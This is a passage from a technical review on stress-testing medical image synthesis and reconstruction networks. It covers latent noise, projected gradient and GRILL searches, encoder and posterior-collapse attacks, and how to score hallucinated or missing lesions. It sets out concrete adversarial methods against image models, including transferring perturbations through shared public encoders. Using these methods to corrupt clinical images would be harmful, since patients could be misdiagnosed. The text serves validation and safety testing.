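A correlation of 0.54 means that the score accounts for about 29% of the variation in Dice. That makes it useful for sorting images but not for approving a single one. Tomczak and colleagues suggest that the score works where the outlining program also works, and the three best rows fit this. The bottom rows fit less well, because T1 to T2 had a better Dice than T2 to CT but a much lower correlation. If the score only works on images that are fairly good, it would fail on the poor ones, where a user most needs a warning.

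The dataset is too small to settle the matter. If each of the ten patients counts as one independent observation, a correlation of 0.54 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.14 to 0.87. Slices from the same patient add some information, but much less than slices from new patients would. The paper also reports only the absolute values of its correlations, so a reader has to assume that higher confidence went with better outlines rather than worse ones.

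Tomczak and colleagues trained UP-GAN, a rival network that predicts its own uncertainty alongside the image. Its correlations with Dice ranged from 0.001 to 0.25. Latent noise did better than UP-GAN in five of the six directions, all except T1 to T2.

### Why random noise misses a rare weak direction

Even with thousands of patients, random noise would have a blind spot because the latent has so many dimensions. Suppose the latent has 16,384 numbers, as in the earlier MRI example, and a linear decoder amplifies changes in one direction by a factor of 100 but leaves changes in every other direction the same size. A change of length 1 along the amplified direction alters the output by 100 units.

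A random change of length 1 spreads over all 16,384 directions, so on average its squared component along any one of them is 1/16,384. The typical (root-mean-square) change in the output is

$$\sqrt{\frac{100^2 + 16{,}383}{16{,}384}} \approx 1.27 \text{ units}.$$

Without the weak direction, it would be exactly 1. The worst change is therefore about 79 times the typical one, even though both perturbations have the same length.

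More draws barely help. The largest output change among ten random draws is typically about 1.7 units, and among a million draws it is about 4. Smaller latents narrow the gap only a little. *Is your uncertainty map wrong, or is its target?* (Ribas and Oliveras Tous, 2026) examined a public latent diffusion model for brain MRI slices with 4,096 numbers in its latent. The same calculation gives a typical change of 1.86 for that model. A tester could make the noise 128 times longer, so that it typically moves the larger latent by one unit along the weak direction, but the noise would then be 128 times the budget.

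The variance map can be more informative than these totals suggest. Suppose the weak direction controls a lesion of 5 by 5 pixels in a 256 by 256 image, and the other directions affect all pixels about equally. Under random changes of length 1, the brightness of the lesion's pixels typically moves by about 0.16, against 0.004 elsewhere. None of the changed images comes close to losing the lesion, but the map shows a spot with about 40 times the spread of its surroundings. A tester who checks the map as well as the average can see where to search more thoroughly. The spot does not appear if the effect of the weak direction spreads over the whole image, and it may not appear in a real, nonlinear decoder if the lesion stays stable up to some threshold and then vanishes.

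### Repeated sampling in recent work

With a diffusion model, the tester can leave the latent unchanged and run the tool many times with different starting noise. Ou, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty as a Proxy for Semantic Correctness in Diffusion-Based Medical Image Synthesis*, compared the spread between such runs with five other scores. Their model computes a contrast-enhanced CT of the abdominal aorta from a plain CT and at the same time outlines the lumen, the channel through which blood flows. They treated pixels where this outline disagreed with an expert's as errors, then measured how well the spread identified them.

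They measured this with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen incorrect pixel gets a higher score than a randomly chosen correct one (0.5 is guessing). They also tested whether each score could identify slices with a vascular stent, a metal or fabric tube absent from the training data. The last column gives the range across four ways of reducing a map to one number.

| What varies between runs | AUROC for wrong pixels | AUROC for stents |
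|---|---|---|
| Starting noise | 0.81 | 0.79–0.85 |
| Parts of the network switched off at random (MC dropout) | 0.83 | 0.77–0.83 |
| Weights drawn from a second network (HyperDiff) | 0.82 | 0.75–0.81 |
| Rotated, scaled or re-cropped input | 0.79 | 0.80–0.85 |
| Four separately trained models | 0.69 | 0.78–0.81 |
| Approximate uncertainty of the last layer (BayesDiff) | 0.49 | 0.48–0.82 |

For whole images, the starting-noise score had an AUROC above 0.9 for severe failures, defined as a lumen Dice below 0.65. All the scores became less informative as Ou and colleagues counted milder errors as failures, and they discriminated poorly among good images. The stent result is better than Tomczak and colleagues' result with tumours, though a stent is also much less like a network's training data than a tumour is. The study is larger and better controlled than the 2022 one, with 1,316 test slices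 from 20 patients and a further 61 patients from five other hospitals. But it measured only the lumen, and a model could reproduce the lumen perfectly and still lose a small lesion in the liver.

Ribas and Oliveras Tous tested models that predict a patient's follow-up scan from an earlier one. They compared the spread of 20 full runs with a probe that needs less compute, which adds noise to one finished prediction 15 or 30 times and measures how much the denoiser's response varies. Both tracked the true error poorly in the tissue that had changed most between visits, which is troubling because doctors order follow-up scans to find these changes. On brain MRI, the probe's map had a rank correlation of 0.35 with the true error across all tissue, but only 0.13 in the tenth of the tissue that had changed most. The spread of 20 runs did no better there. Region size doesn't explain the drop, since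 random subsets of tissue of the same size averaged 0.38. On lung CT, the correlation fell from 0.69 to 0.27 for the 20 runs and from 0.67 to 0.10 for the probe.

One likely reason is that a model can be wrong in the same way every time. *MRI-to-CT synthesis using drifting models* (2026) treats a low spread across 20 runs as a sign of reliability, but a model that draws the same false bone in all 20 would show no spread there. *Geometry-Aware Diffusion Approximate Posterior Sampling for Sparse-View and Limited-Angle CT* (2026), which concerns reconstruction, is more careful and treats maps of this spread as descriptions of the sampler, not as calibrated uncertainty. *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (2026) warns that poorly calibrated scores can make hallucinations look like confident features.

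There is some direct evidence that a network's outputs can agree without being correct. In *Towards Reliable AI-Based Histological Staining*, Siddiqui, Friebel and colleagues (2026) trained six kinds of translation network to convert images of mouse liver from one microscope stain to another. Agreement between retrained copies of a network was largely independent of how accurately its images showed the amount of collagen. The test set had only five animals and consisted of microscope images rather than scans, but one of the networks was CycleGAN, which changed diagnoses most in Cohen and colleagues' MRI experiment.

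A high spread can also mislead. When Rassmann and colleagues averaged ten runs of their diffusion model on brain MRI, the result was almost identical to the model's single-step prediction (SSIM 0.997). The runs had differed mostly in imitated scanner noise, so a map of their spread would show little about anatomy. In pelvic CT computed from MRI, however, single runs contained invented organ shapes and textures that faded with averaging, so the spread would have been a useful warning.

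Some developers use the spread to repair the image as well as to score it. *ReDiff* (2026), which turns low-field MRI into high-field MRI, generates several candidates, keeps the ones closest to the average and gives less weight to uncertain regions. This improved average image quality, but it could do harm in a rare case. If only one candidate shows a faint lesion, that candidate is more likely to be discarded.

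The result also depends on where the probe starts. Ribas and Oliveras Tous set the unknown follow-up scan to zero, an input unlike anything in training, and probed from there. The map looked smooth and plausible, but its correlation with the true error was 0.004. Probing around a real prediction raised the correlation to 0.65. Latent noise with a factor of 3 may also give the decoder inputs unlike those it saw in training. Tomczak and colleagues reported scores only at that noise level, so a tester who copies their method should repeat it with less noise.

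### When the cheap test is enough

If random noise within the agreed length limit causes a failure, the tester can report it without searching further. For example, if one of ten random changes to the latent, each within the limit, removes a 3 mm lesion, that disproves the claim that no such change exists for that patient.

The random-noise test is also a reasonable monitor for gross errors in daily use. *Hallucination in Medical Imaging AI* (2026) points out that scores of this kind need no correct image for comparison, so a hospital can run them on every scan. Even the 400 runs that Ou and colleagues used took only 42 seconds per test case. A hospital could order a real scan for the few percent of patients whose images are most uncertain. Choosing the threshold is harder because it requires knowing how the score relates to actual errors. Without matched pairs of images, the usual substitute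 is to compare whole sets. *Trustworthy image-to-image translation* (Bench, Ahmed and Thomas, 2025), which worked on unpaired mammograms, notes that this would need tens of thousands of images.

Enough random draws can also estimate how often a tool fails under ordinary variation. After ten draws without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. A tester needs about 3,000 draws without a failure to show that the rate is below one in 1,000, and the result holds only for the kind of noise drawn. A claim about every permitted change needs a gradient-based search, because even a million random draws in the linear example typically reach only 4% of the worst change.

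## Searching for the worst perturbation

In a gradient search, a tester who has the model's weights calculates which small change would alter the output fastest, makes that change, and repeats from the new position. In the linear example above, one large gradient step from a random starting point typically reaches more than 99.9% of the worst output change, compared with 4% for a million random draws.

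None of the studies cited here searches for the worst perturbation to the latent of a medical synthesis or editing tool. The latent searches below ran on faces, clothes, handwritten digits and everyday photographs. In medicine, Morshuis and colleagues searched for the worst change to raw MRI measurements, and Tomczak and colleagues added random noise to latents. A medical study of this kind may exist elsewhere. The methods should also work on medical tools, but there is no good reason to expect effects of the same size.

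### Projected gradient search

Write $\delta$ for the change to an input image $x$, $r$ for the budget, and $L(\delta)$ for the objective, which is the quantity the tester wants to make as large as possible. The standard method, projected gradient search, works like this:

1. Start from a tiny random $\delta$. With no change at all, the damage is zero, its lowest possible value, so the slope there is zero too and gives the search no direction.
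2. Compute the gradient $g$, the rate at which $L$ rises as each number in $\delta$ increases. Software does this by working backwards through the network from the output (backpropagation).
3. Move in that direction: $\delta \leftarrow \delta + \eta g$, where $\eta$ is the step size. Many versions use only the sign of each number in $g$.
4. If $\delta$ now exceeds the budget, replace it with the nearest change that the budget allows. Under a Euclidean budget of 1, the change (0.9, 1.2) has length 1.5 and shrinks to (0.6, 0.8). Under an L∞ budget of 1, it becomes (0.9, 1).
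5. Repeat from step 2, often tens or hundreds of times, and keep the worst change found.

For a direct latent perturbation, the tester applies the same steps to the latent $z$ instead of the image.

The gradient describes only the immediate surroundings of the current point, so the search can settle on a change that is worse than its neighbours but far from the worst overall. Kuzina, Welling and Tomczak (2021) noticed in *Diagnosing Vulnerability of Variational Auto-Encoders to Adversarial Attacks* that different starting points led to different perturbations, so they ran six searches for each of 50 pictures of clothing. A medical tester should likewise run several searches from different starting points for each patient.

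### What to maximise

The tester also has to choose the objective. Let $E$ be the encoder, $D$ the rest of the tool and $d$ a measure of distance. An input change $\delta$ then causes a latent change $A$ and an output change $B$:

$$A(\delta) = d\big(E(x+\delta),\, E(x)\big), \qquad B(\delta) = d\big(D(E(x+\delta)),\, D(E(x))\big).$$

Maximising $A$ takes little computation because the search needs only the encoder. Maximising $B$ requires gradients through the entire tool, which takes a lot of computation if the tool contains dozens of denoising steps. Using $A$ as a substitute for $B$ avoids that computation, but it assumes that the latent that moves furthest will give the most distorted image.

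This can go badly wrong. Suppose the input has only two numbers. The encoder multiplies the first by 2 and the second by 0.01, and the decoder multiplies the resulting latents by 0.1 and 1,000, respectively. The input perturbation can have a Euclidean length of at most 1.

| Objective | Input change found | Latent change | Output change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent change | (1, 0) | 2 | 0.2 |
| Output change | (0, 1) | 0.01 | 10 |
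| Product of the two | about (0.71, 0.71) | 1.41 | 7.07 |

The search for the largest latent change uses the whole perturbation budget on the first input number, because the encoder amplifies that number most. The resulting output change is 0.2, but another permitted input could cause a change 50 times as large.

Results from Kuzina and colleagues hint at the same effect in a real network. They attacked NVAE, a variational autoencoder with many levels of latents, by looking for a small change to one photograph of a face that would give it the latents of another. When they targeted only the top level, their measure of latent change was 270, and the output's structural similarity to the normal output fell to 0.25. Targeting eight levels moved the latents further (803) but changed the picture less (a similarity of 0.46). In both cases the altered input was almost identical to the original (0.99).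 The comparison is rough, because the second figure for latent change may include more levels than the first.

*GRILL* (Ramanaik, Roy and colleagues, 2025) also tested the product $A \times B$. Maximising a product is equivalent to maximising $\log A + \log B$, so doubling the latent change counts as much as doubling the output change, whatever their units. The sum $A + B$ would mostly follow whichever term had larger values. In the example, maximising the product still finds an output change of only 7.07, which is 71% of the worst, so a tester who uses it should finish with some steps that maximise output change alone.

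### When the search runs out of gradient

The output objective gives the right answer in the example, but a deep network may need a different one because the gradient of the output can nearly vanish before it reaches the input.

Near any given image, a network layer behaves roughly like a linear map that stretches changes in some directions and shrinks them in others, by factors called singular values. A change along a direction with a singular value of 0.000001 comes out of the layer a million times smaller. Backpropagation sends the gradient through the same layers in reverse, and each layer scales it by the same factors. If one or more layers have near-zero singular values, the gradient may give the search almost no information about the corresponding directions.

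In a purely linear system this would do no harm, since a direction with a tiny gradient would also have a tiny effect on the output. But in a real network the factor only holds close to the current image. Suppose a decoder draws a lesion with brightness

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-20(s - 0.5)}},$$

where $s$ is a number in the latent, and $s = 1.5$ for this patient. The brightness is almost exactly 1. Reducing $s$ to zero would reduce the brightness to 0.00005 and erase the lesion. Yet the slope at $s = 1.5$ is only about 0.00000004, and ordinary 32-bit arithmetic can round it to zero. A search for output change gets no signal from the lesion, so it spends its budget on parts of the image that respond at once, such as the background. Afterwards the tool looks robust, although a change of 1.5 in one number would have removed the lesion.

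A search for latent change avoids this problem because $s$ itself still responds to the input. However, its objective does not favor lowering $s$ over raising it, and raising it leaves the lesion in place, which is another reason to use several starting points.

The product objective combines both signals. Its gradient is

$$\nabla (AB) = A\,\nabla B + B\,\nabla A,$$

so if the decoder flattens $\nabla B$, the second term can still move the search. Ramanaik and colleagues then extended the idea to every layer. Their GRILL objective multiplies the output change by the sum of the changes after each layer before the output:

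$$B(\delta) \sum_{k=1}^{n-1} A_k(\delta),$$

where $A_k$ is the change in the output of layer $k$ and $n$ is the number of layers. Each layer has its own term, so a flat layer in the middle no longer blocks the signal from the layers before it.

The restored term $B\,\nabla A$ contains the output change, so if the output hasn't changed at all and its slope is zero, the whole gradient is zero and GRILL is stuck too. In practice, some part of the image will nearly always have changed a little. Ramanaik and colleagues also used the Adam optimiser, which scales up steps when gradients are small. GRILL keeps the latents moving, which makes them more likely to cross a threshold like the one in the lesion example, but it has no special ability to find one.

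### What GRILL found

Ramanaik and colleagues tested five autoencoders. β-VAE and TC-VAE are fairly simple variational autoencoders, NVAE has many levels of latents, DiffAE decodes with a diffusion model, and MAE learns by filling in hidden patches of an image. All the data were natural images, from two collections of face photographs and ImageNet, a large set of everyday photographs. They evaluated each combination of objective and distance measure on 2,000 samples. For each combination and budget, they optimised a single pattern and added it to every image.

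The table compares the best GRILL version with the best simpler search at the three largest budgets, using the average Euclidean change in the output.

| Model | Best simpler objective | Extra output change from GRILL |
|---|---|---|
| NVAE | Latent change | 38% to 57% |
| DiffAE | Latent change | 14% to 16% |
| TC-VAE | Output change | 2% to 13% |
| β-VAE | Output change | −5% to 4% |
| MAE | Output change | −1.3% to −0.3% |

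This broadly fits the explanation, since NVAE has near-zero singular values in several layers and DiffAE has them in the last layer of its encoder, while the other three models have none that small. TC-VAE is an exception, because GRILL gained up to 13% on it even though it has no badly flattened layers to repair. Gradient histograms support the explanation more directly. On NVAE, the gradients of the latent-change search clustered tightly around zero, while GRILL's were more spread out.

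GRILL's largest gains were on NVAE and DiffAE. Because decoding is slow in these two models, the researchers compared GRILL only with the latent-change search and confined both to the encoder. The results therefore don't show whether a full search for output change would have matched GRILL. Where they ran both simpler objectives, searching for output change was more effective. On β-VAE at the largest budget, it caused an average change of 14.7, compared with 10.3 for the latent-change search.

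The distance measure can matter more than the objective. On DiffAE, with the same budget, a latent-change search caused an output change of 45 when it measured Euclidean distance and 81 when it measured the angle between latents. GRILL raised this to 94. A tester with limited time might do better trying two or three distance measures than implementing a more elaborate objective.

Ramanaik and colleagues also tested variants of GRILL on NVAE. The damage increased steadily as they raised the share of layers used from 30% to 100%. Summing the layer changes without multiplying by the output change was much less effective, so the multiplication appears to be essential to the method.

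None of these figures is the kind of failure rate a clinical claim needs. A single pattern that has to work on 2,000 faces will usually damage any one of them less than a pattern made for that face, and the same would apply to patients. A universal pattern could represent a fixed scanner fault, but the FLAIR claim set out earlier concerns the worst change for each patient, which requires a separate search for each one. Ramanaik and colleagues ran separate searches on NVAE and DiffAE but report the results only as example pictures. On DiffAE, these searches limited the change to each pixel value to 0.08, compared with 0.22 to 0.30 in the universal tests summarised above.

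GRILL also needs the model's weights and a continuous latent, so it does not directly apply to generators that choose each part of the latent from a fixed list of codes.

### Attacking through the encoder

An encoder attack changes the input image, while a direct latent perturbation changes the latent after the encoder has run. Encoder attacks on generative models date back to at least 2017, when Kos, Fischer and Song described them in *Adversarial Examples for Generative Models*. In their scenario, two people save bandwidth by sending each other latents instead of pictures, and an attacker gives the sender a harmless-looking picture whose latent decodes into something else. The researchers demonstrated such attacks on autoencoders trained on digits, house numbers and faces.

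In 2023 the same technique became a way to protect photographs from unwanted editing. Salman, Khaddaj and colleagues (2023), in *Raising the Cost of Malicious AI-Powered Image Editing*, presented a method known as PhotoGuard, which adds a faint perturbation to a photo so that Stable Diffusion v1.5 can no longer edit it convincingly. Their encoder attack searches for the input change that brings the photo's latent as close as possible to a target, such as the latent of a plain grey image:

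$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \|E(x+\delta) - z_{\text{target}}\|_2^2.$$

In their second method, the diffusion attack, they instead try to make the final edited image grey, so the gradient has to pass through the denoising steps as well. The full process did not fit in the memory of a 40 GB graphics card, so they computed gradients through only a few steps.

They made 60 edits and compared each with the edit of the unperturbed photo. The average SSIM was 0.75 with random noise of the same size, 0.58 with the encoder attack and 0.50 with the diffusion attack. Relative to random noise, the encoder attack lowered SSIM about two thirds as much as the diffusion attack, which needs more computation. The attacks also affected the edits differently. In one example, the user asked for a wedding photo of two men. After the encoder attack, the edit still showed wedding suits, with visible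 flaws, but after the diffusion attack it did not follow the instruction.

The posterior-collapse attack needs no target image. Guo, Lei and colleagues (2024), in *A Grey-box Attack against Latent Diffusion Model-based Image Editing by Posterior Collapse*, worked with the variational encoder's mean $\mu_i$ and spread $\sigma_i$ for each number in the latent. They search for an input change that minimises

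$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_i \left(\frac{\sigma_i^2 + \mu_i^2}{v} - 1 + \ln\frac{v}{\sigma_i^2}\right),$$

where $v$ is a variance that they choose. The sum reaches zero when every mean is 0 and every variance is $v$. The latent then has the same distribution whatever the image shows, so it carries no information about the image. In a medical test, someone could restrict the sum to the positions over a lesion, which would ask whether a small input change can make the encoder drop the lesion while keeping the rest of the scan.

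This attack needs only the encoder, which holds 3.39% of the model's parameters. Guo and colleagues point out that different latent diffusion models often share nearly the same encoder (Stable Diffusion 2.0 uses a fine-tuned version of the one in 1.5), and they report that perturbations made with one model also work on other models. A hospital testing a closed product built on a public encoder might therefore be able to run the search on the public encoder and then submit the altered scans to the product.

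### Starting after the encoder

Lu and Chen (2023), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Generative Autoencoders in the Latent Space*, perturbed latents directly, searching within a distance $\varepsilon$ of a latent $z_0$ for the one that changes the decoded image most. They tested three kinds of variational autoencoder on handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and faces, with latents of only 10, 30 and 128 numbers respectively. In all cases the decoded images got steadily worse as $\varepsilon$ grew. At $\varepsilon = 1.0$, a search on the digit model could turn the output almost entirely black.

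They describe effective changes to the latent as small, but that depends on the latent's scale. Training pushes the latents of a variational autoencoder towards a standard normal distribution, in which a latent of 10 numbers has a typical length of $\sqrt{10}$, or about 3.2. A change of length 1 is nearly a third of that. However, their search was crude. It took only ten steps, each moving every number by 1, which is at least as large as the whole budget in the digit and clothing tests. Finer steps might have found worse changes within the same budget.

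Lu and Chen also found that autoencoders without random noise in the encoder were more robust than variational ones. The advantage was clear on digits, where their SSIM-based robustness score was about 0.203 against 0.183, but tiny on faces, where it was about 0.2252 against 0.2243. These results give little reason to prefer either type for a medical tool, whose latent may have thousands of numbers.

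Their definition allows perturbed latents that no input could produce. This is reasonable for their intended application, which is systems that transmit latents over a channel where interference or an attacker could alter them. In a hospital, the encoder and decoder usually run inside the same program, so a latent that no scan produces will normally not reach the decoder.

A test that starts at the latent can also miss the weakest part of the system. *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification* (Yang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) describes how small perturbations to a few photos of a person can ruin the fine-tuning that teaches Stable Diffusion to draw that person. Yang and colleagues took a gradient search that normally alters the photos and applied it directly to their latents, bypassing the encoder. The perturbed latents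 decoded to pictures with an odd change of style, and the fine-tuned model mostly reproduced that style, without the severe distortions that the search causes when it goes through the encoder. They concluded that latent diffusion models are easy to disrupt mainly because their encoders are vulnerable, and that the denoising network is very robust by comparison.

They also compared how the inner layers of a diffusion model with no encoder responded to clean and perturbed images. The difference grew in the middle of the network's second half and then shrank before the output. They suggest this is due to connections that carry information from early layers straight to late ones.

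This is fairly weak evidence about medical tools. The experiments were small, Yang and colleagues show the results mainly as pictures, and they disturbed the training of a model, whereas a validation test disturbs a finished one. With MasaCtrl, an editing method that needs no training, perturbed photos reduced image quality in some cases, but less than in fine-tuning. The encoder's weakness might therefore be milder in a medical editor whose weights are fixed. Still, PhotoGuard also found this weakness in a finished editor, where attacking the encoder alone could cause most of the damage.

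Lu and Chen's decoders failed easily when the search started at the latent. This is compatible with the earlier result, because their models had no denoising network between latent and image, and their budgets were large compared with the latents. Neither result shows which part of a particular medical tool is weaker, so a tester has to search from both starting points.

### Can an input produce the latent?

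A free search of the latent can overstate the worst case, even when its radius is the largest latent change that a permitted input can cause. In the example with two numbers, that radius is 2 and the true worst-case output change is 10. The search instead finds the latent change (0, 2), which the decoder turns into an output change of 2,000. No permitted input can cause this latent change, because an input change within the budget moves the second latent number by at most 0.01. Moving it by 2 would require an input change of 200, which is 200 times the budget.

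The reachable latents in this example form an ellipse that extends 2 units from centre to edge in one direction and 0.01 in the other, covering 0.5% of the circle that the tester searched. In a latent with thousands of dimensions, the reachable share could be much smaller, and an unconstrained gradient search moves toward the most damaging point in the unreachable part.

The same objection applies to a latent budget based on repeat scans, which limits the size of a change but not its direction. A better budget would allow large changes only in directions where repeat scans vary. Estimating all those directions for a latent code of 16,384 numbers would take far more repeat scans than any hospital is likely to have, so in practice the tester has to check each failure individually.

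The most direct check is to look for an input that produces the latent. If the latent search reports a failure at $z^*$, the tester runs another search for

$$\min_{\|\delta\| \le r} \|E(x + \delta) - z^*\|,$$

then feeds the best $x + \delta$ through the whole tool and sees whether the failure is still there. The last part is necessary because the match will rarely be exact. In the example, the best permitted input is (0, 1), which leaves a gap of 1.99 and changes the output by 10 instead of 2,000.

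If the failure persists, the tester has an actual image that causes it and doesn't need to argue that the latent is reachable. If it disappears, the conclusion is less certain, because the search for a matching input can get stuck or lose its gradient. The latent may also be unreachable from this patient's scan but close to the latent of another patient's ordinary scan. Comparing $z^*$ with the latents of many real scans would help detect this. A failure with no known input is still worth reporting to the developer, because it identifies a direction that the decoder amplifies too strongly, but the report should not describe it as something that could happen to a patient.

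Next, the perturbation has to survive the processing that real images go through. A search can change pixel values by fractions, but most scans are stored as whole numbers. Suppose the two inputs in the example are grey levels and the budget is 0.4. The search finds an output change of 4, but rounding to the nearest grey level removes the perturbation. With a budget of 1, the perturbation would survive rounding.

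Resampling can also remove a perturbation. Many tools first convert a scan to a fixed pixel size, which averages neighbouring pixels. A chequerboard pattern that alternately raises and lowers pixels by one level cancels out exactly when the software averages 2 by 2 blocks, but a perturbation that brightens the whole block by one level passes through unchanged. The tester should therefore save the altered image in the usual file format, load it through the tool's normal preprocessing and repeat the run with several random seeds.

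Denoising is another possible obstacle. Yang and colleagues describe purification, in which a diffusion model removes most of an adversarial perturbation by adding noise to the image and then denoising it. The more noise the model adds, the harder it is to tell purified clean images from purified perturbed ones. Many editing tools also begin by adding noise to the input's latent, so they might remove some perturbations by accident. But Yang and colleagues also designed perturbations to persist through purification, and these still distorted the results. If a perturbation disappears in preprocessing or denoising, the tester should therefore repeat the search with that step included before concluding that the tool is safe.

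### Failures that also occur by chance

A search over a diffusion model's starting noise needs no matching input, but it has to find noise that random sampling could plausibly produce. *Discovering Failure Modes of Text-guided Diffusion Models via Adversarial Search* (Liu, Kortylewski and colleagues, 2023) provides the best evidence among the studies discussed here that a search can do this, though its models generate images of everyday objects from text prompts.

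Researchers gave models such as Stable Diffusion v2.1 a prompt of the form "a photo of a cat" and searched for starting noise that would produce an image without a recognisable cat. They could change each number in the noise by at most 1. The gradient tended to vanish over the many denoising steps, so during the search they added a shortcut that fed the perturbation directly into an intermediate step, with a weight of 0.1. They removed the shortcut before generating the final image. When they compared 256,000 images made with and without it, a classifier's top prediction differed in only 0.02% of pairs.

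The search also needed an automatic way to check whether the object was present. It used image classifiers, and gradient searches are good at finding images that classifiers get wrong. When the check relied on a group of ordinary classifiers, people confirmed only 32.5% of the supposed failures in a small test; in the rest, the object was present and the classifiers had missed it. That share rose to 77.5% after Liu and colleagues added a classifier that uses only outlines.

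In the main test on Stable Diffusion v2.1, with 512 runs over 20 kinds of object, people confirmed failures in 80.7% of Liu and colleagues' searches, against 12.5% for standard projected gradient search. Liu and colleagues also checked whether the noise looked like a draw from a normal distribution, using its mean, its variance and a statistical test of normality. They classed 12.7% of their successful noise patterns as outliers, against 75.0% for the standard search. The standard search doesn't account for whether the noise looks normal, so most of its successful patterns are ones a user would almost never get.

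Passing the check is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the check tests the distribution of the numbers but not their positions. A random draw with its numbers sorted from smallest to largest would pass, although the generator would practically never produce it.

Liu and colleagues also found that failures occurred across regions of the noise space, not just at isolated points. Starting from noise that gave a distorted image, they widened the allowed range of each number until the failure stopped or the noise became an outlier. Every sample they took from the resulting region gave a similarly distorted image, even with different prompts. They argue that the failures must therefore have a non-zero probability in normal use. That is true, but the probability could be tiny. If the noise has 16,384 numbers and the region includes the middle 99% of each one's distribution, the probability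 that a random draw falls inside is $0.99^{16384}$, or about $10^{-72}$. The full set of failing noise could be far larger than this region, so the calculation doesn't show that failures are rare either.

Random sampling gives a much better answer. Liu and colleagues chose five objects for which the search had succeeded quickly (umbrella, basketball, car, unicycle and alp) and generated 25,000 images with ordinary random noise. Some of the noise found by the search gave natural-looking pictures that simply lacked the requested object, such as a suitable background with nothing in it, which is the closest parallel to a missing lesion.

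| Model | Searches that found a missing object | Random images with the object missing |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion v2.1 | 32.0% | 2.7% |
| Stable Diffusion v1.5 | 41.5% | 9.2% |
| GLIDE | 96.5% | 50.5% |

The models in which the search succeeded most often also failed most often by chance, but three models are too few to establish a general relationship. The rates also apply to objects that the search had already identified as fragile, so the average object would presumably go missing less often. Still, the failures did occur in ordinary use, and the search had shown where to look for them.

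For a medical image generator, the equivalent would be to search for starting noise that makes a finding disappear and see which kinds of finding are easiest to lose, perhaps small lesions near the edge of the brain. The tester would then run the tool on scans with those findings, using fresh random noise each time, to measure how often it loses them.

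## Deciding whether a changed output is a clinical failure

After a search or a random test, the tester has the tool's ordinary output and its output after the perturbation, which nearly always differ somewhere. The difference is a clinical failure only if it affects something that a doctor or a treatment plan relies on and the perturbed image is the wrong one. Comparing the two outputs with each other can't show which one is wrong. If a lesion was already missing from the ordinary output, the perturbation did not cause the loss, and if the lesion reappears in the perturbed output, the perturbation improved the image. The tester should therefore compare both outputs with a real reference image where one exists.

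Most evidence on scoring changed outputs comes from MRI and CT reconstruction, where researchers can compute a reference image from a full set of measurements. None of the studies below perturbs the latent of a medical image generator and then scores the decoded image.

### A false line in an MRI scan

Buğday and colleagues, who made two reconstruction networks draw a white line that the patient's scan did not contain, ran into most of the difficulties of scoring. They perturbed raw measurements from the public fastMRI dataset, not a latent. Write $z$ for the measurements, $F$ for the network and $y_t$ for the ordinary output with the line drawn on it. The mask $m$ is 1 in the region of the line and 0 elsewhere. The search minimises

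$$\frac{\|m \odot (F(z+\delta) - y_t)\|_2^2}{\|m\|_1} + \frac{\|(1-m) \odot (F(z+\delta) - F(z))\|_2^2}{\|1-m\|_1} \quad \text{with} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le 10^{-6}.$$

The left-hand term falls as the line appears, and the right-hand term penalises any change to the rest of the image. The search starts from random noise and takes 150 steps of size $10^{-7}$, using only the sign of each gradient component. It changes only the real part of each complex-valued measurement.

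The table gives average scores, with standard deviations in brackets. The input columns compare the simple images that an inverse Fourier transform produces from the measurements before and after the perturbation. The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) expresses, in decibels, the average error relative to the brightest value, and a higher PSNR means a smaller error.

| Network and scans | Input SSIM | Output SSIM | Input PSNR | Output PSNR |
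|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNet, single-coil knee | 1.00 | 0.95 (0.10) | 55.6 | 34.2 |
| UNet, multi-coil knee | 1.00 | 0.82 (0.13) | 50.4 | 28.5 |
| UNet, multi-coil brain | 1.00 | 0.68 (0.34) | 61.7 | 26.0 |
| E2E-VarNet, multi-coil knee | 1.00 | 0.93 (0.03) | 50.7 | 31.7 |
| E2E-VarNet, multi-coil brain | 1.00 | 0.98 (0.03) | 60.1 | 41.7 |

For the UNet on brain scans, these averages correspond to an error of about 0.08% of peak brightness in the input and 5% in the output, roughly 60 times as much. The large spread in SSIM means that some outputs barely changed while others were badly damaged. In the published examples, the damage extends far beyond the line. In the brain images it resembles false sulci, and in the knee images it changes the shape of the joint. This may be partly due to the objective, because each term averages over its own region. If the mask covers 100 pixels of a 320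 by 320 image, an error in one of them counts as much as the same error in each of about 1,000 pixels outside the mask.

It is less clear how many of these outputs are clinical failures. Buğday and colleagues themselves judged that the distortions looked biologically plausible and could mislead an expert, and no radiologist checked. They also didn't count the images in which the line appeared. They inferred success from the objective, which was almost always $10^{-8}$ or less, but that number means little without the brightness scale. If the line is only 0.0001 brighter than the tissue around it, leaving it out also gives an objective of $0.0001^2 = 10^{-8}$.

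They conclude that such hallucinations can easily arise from noise alone. The experiment doesn't show this, because they report no control with random noise of the same size, and a perturbation found by a search can be far more damaging than a random one. The control would have needed only one extra reconstruction per scan, since the search already starts from random noise within the budget.

Before each reconstruction, the printed algorithm also clips the real part of every perturbed measurement to the range from 0 to 1. This is puzzling because real parts of MRI measurements are often negative, and clipping would set all of those to zero, which could change them by far more than $10^{-6}$. The near-perfect input scores don't rule this out, because the paper defines them on measurements without the clipping. The step may be a harmless misprint, but if the program does clip the measurements,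 the search optimised each perturbation for distorted data and may have missed worse ones. Anyone who repeats the experiment should check this step in the released code first.

A hospital would not have the unperturbed scan for comparison, so Buğday and colleagues tested whether the errors could be detected without it. They reconstructed each scan again with total variation, a classical method that favours images with few changes in brightness, and measured how well the result agreed with the network's image, hoping that agreement would be visibly worse for perturbed scans. But the scores for clean and perturbed scans overlapped almost entirely on PSNR, SSIM and normalised root-mean-square error. The UNet's brain scans were a partial exception, with an unusual cluster at an SSIM near 0.1, but the overlap was still too large for a reliable threshold.

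A likely reason is that the two methods also disagree on clean scans, by an amount that varies between patients. If their SSIM ranged from 0.75 to 0.90 on clean scans, for example, a false line that lowered it by 0.002 would be impossible to pick out. This is an argument against whole-image scores. Comparing the two reconstructions region by region might work better.

### Features that disappear

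A reconstruction can also lose a real feature. Cheng and colleagues searched for such losses in 2020, and Buğday and colleagues reprint one of their examples, a knee image from which a network had removed the signs of a torn meniscus.

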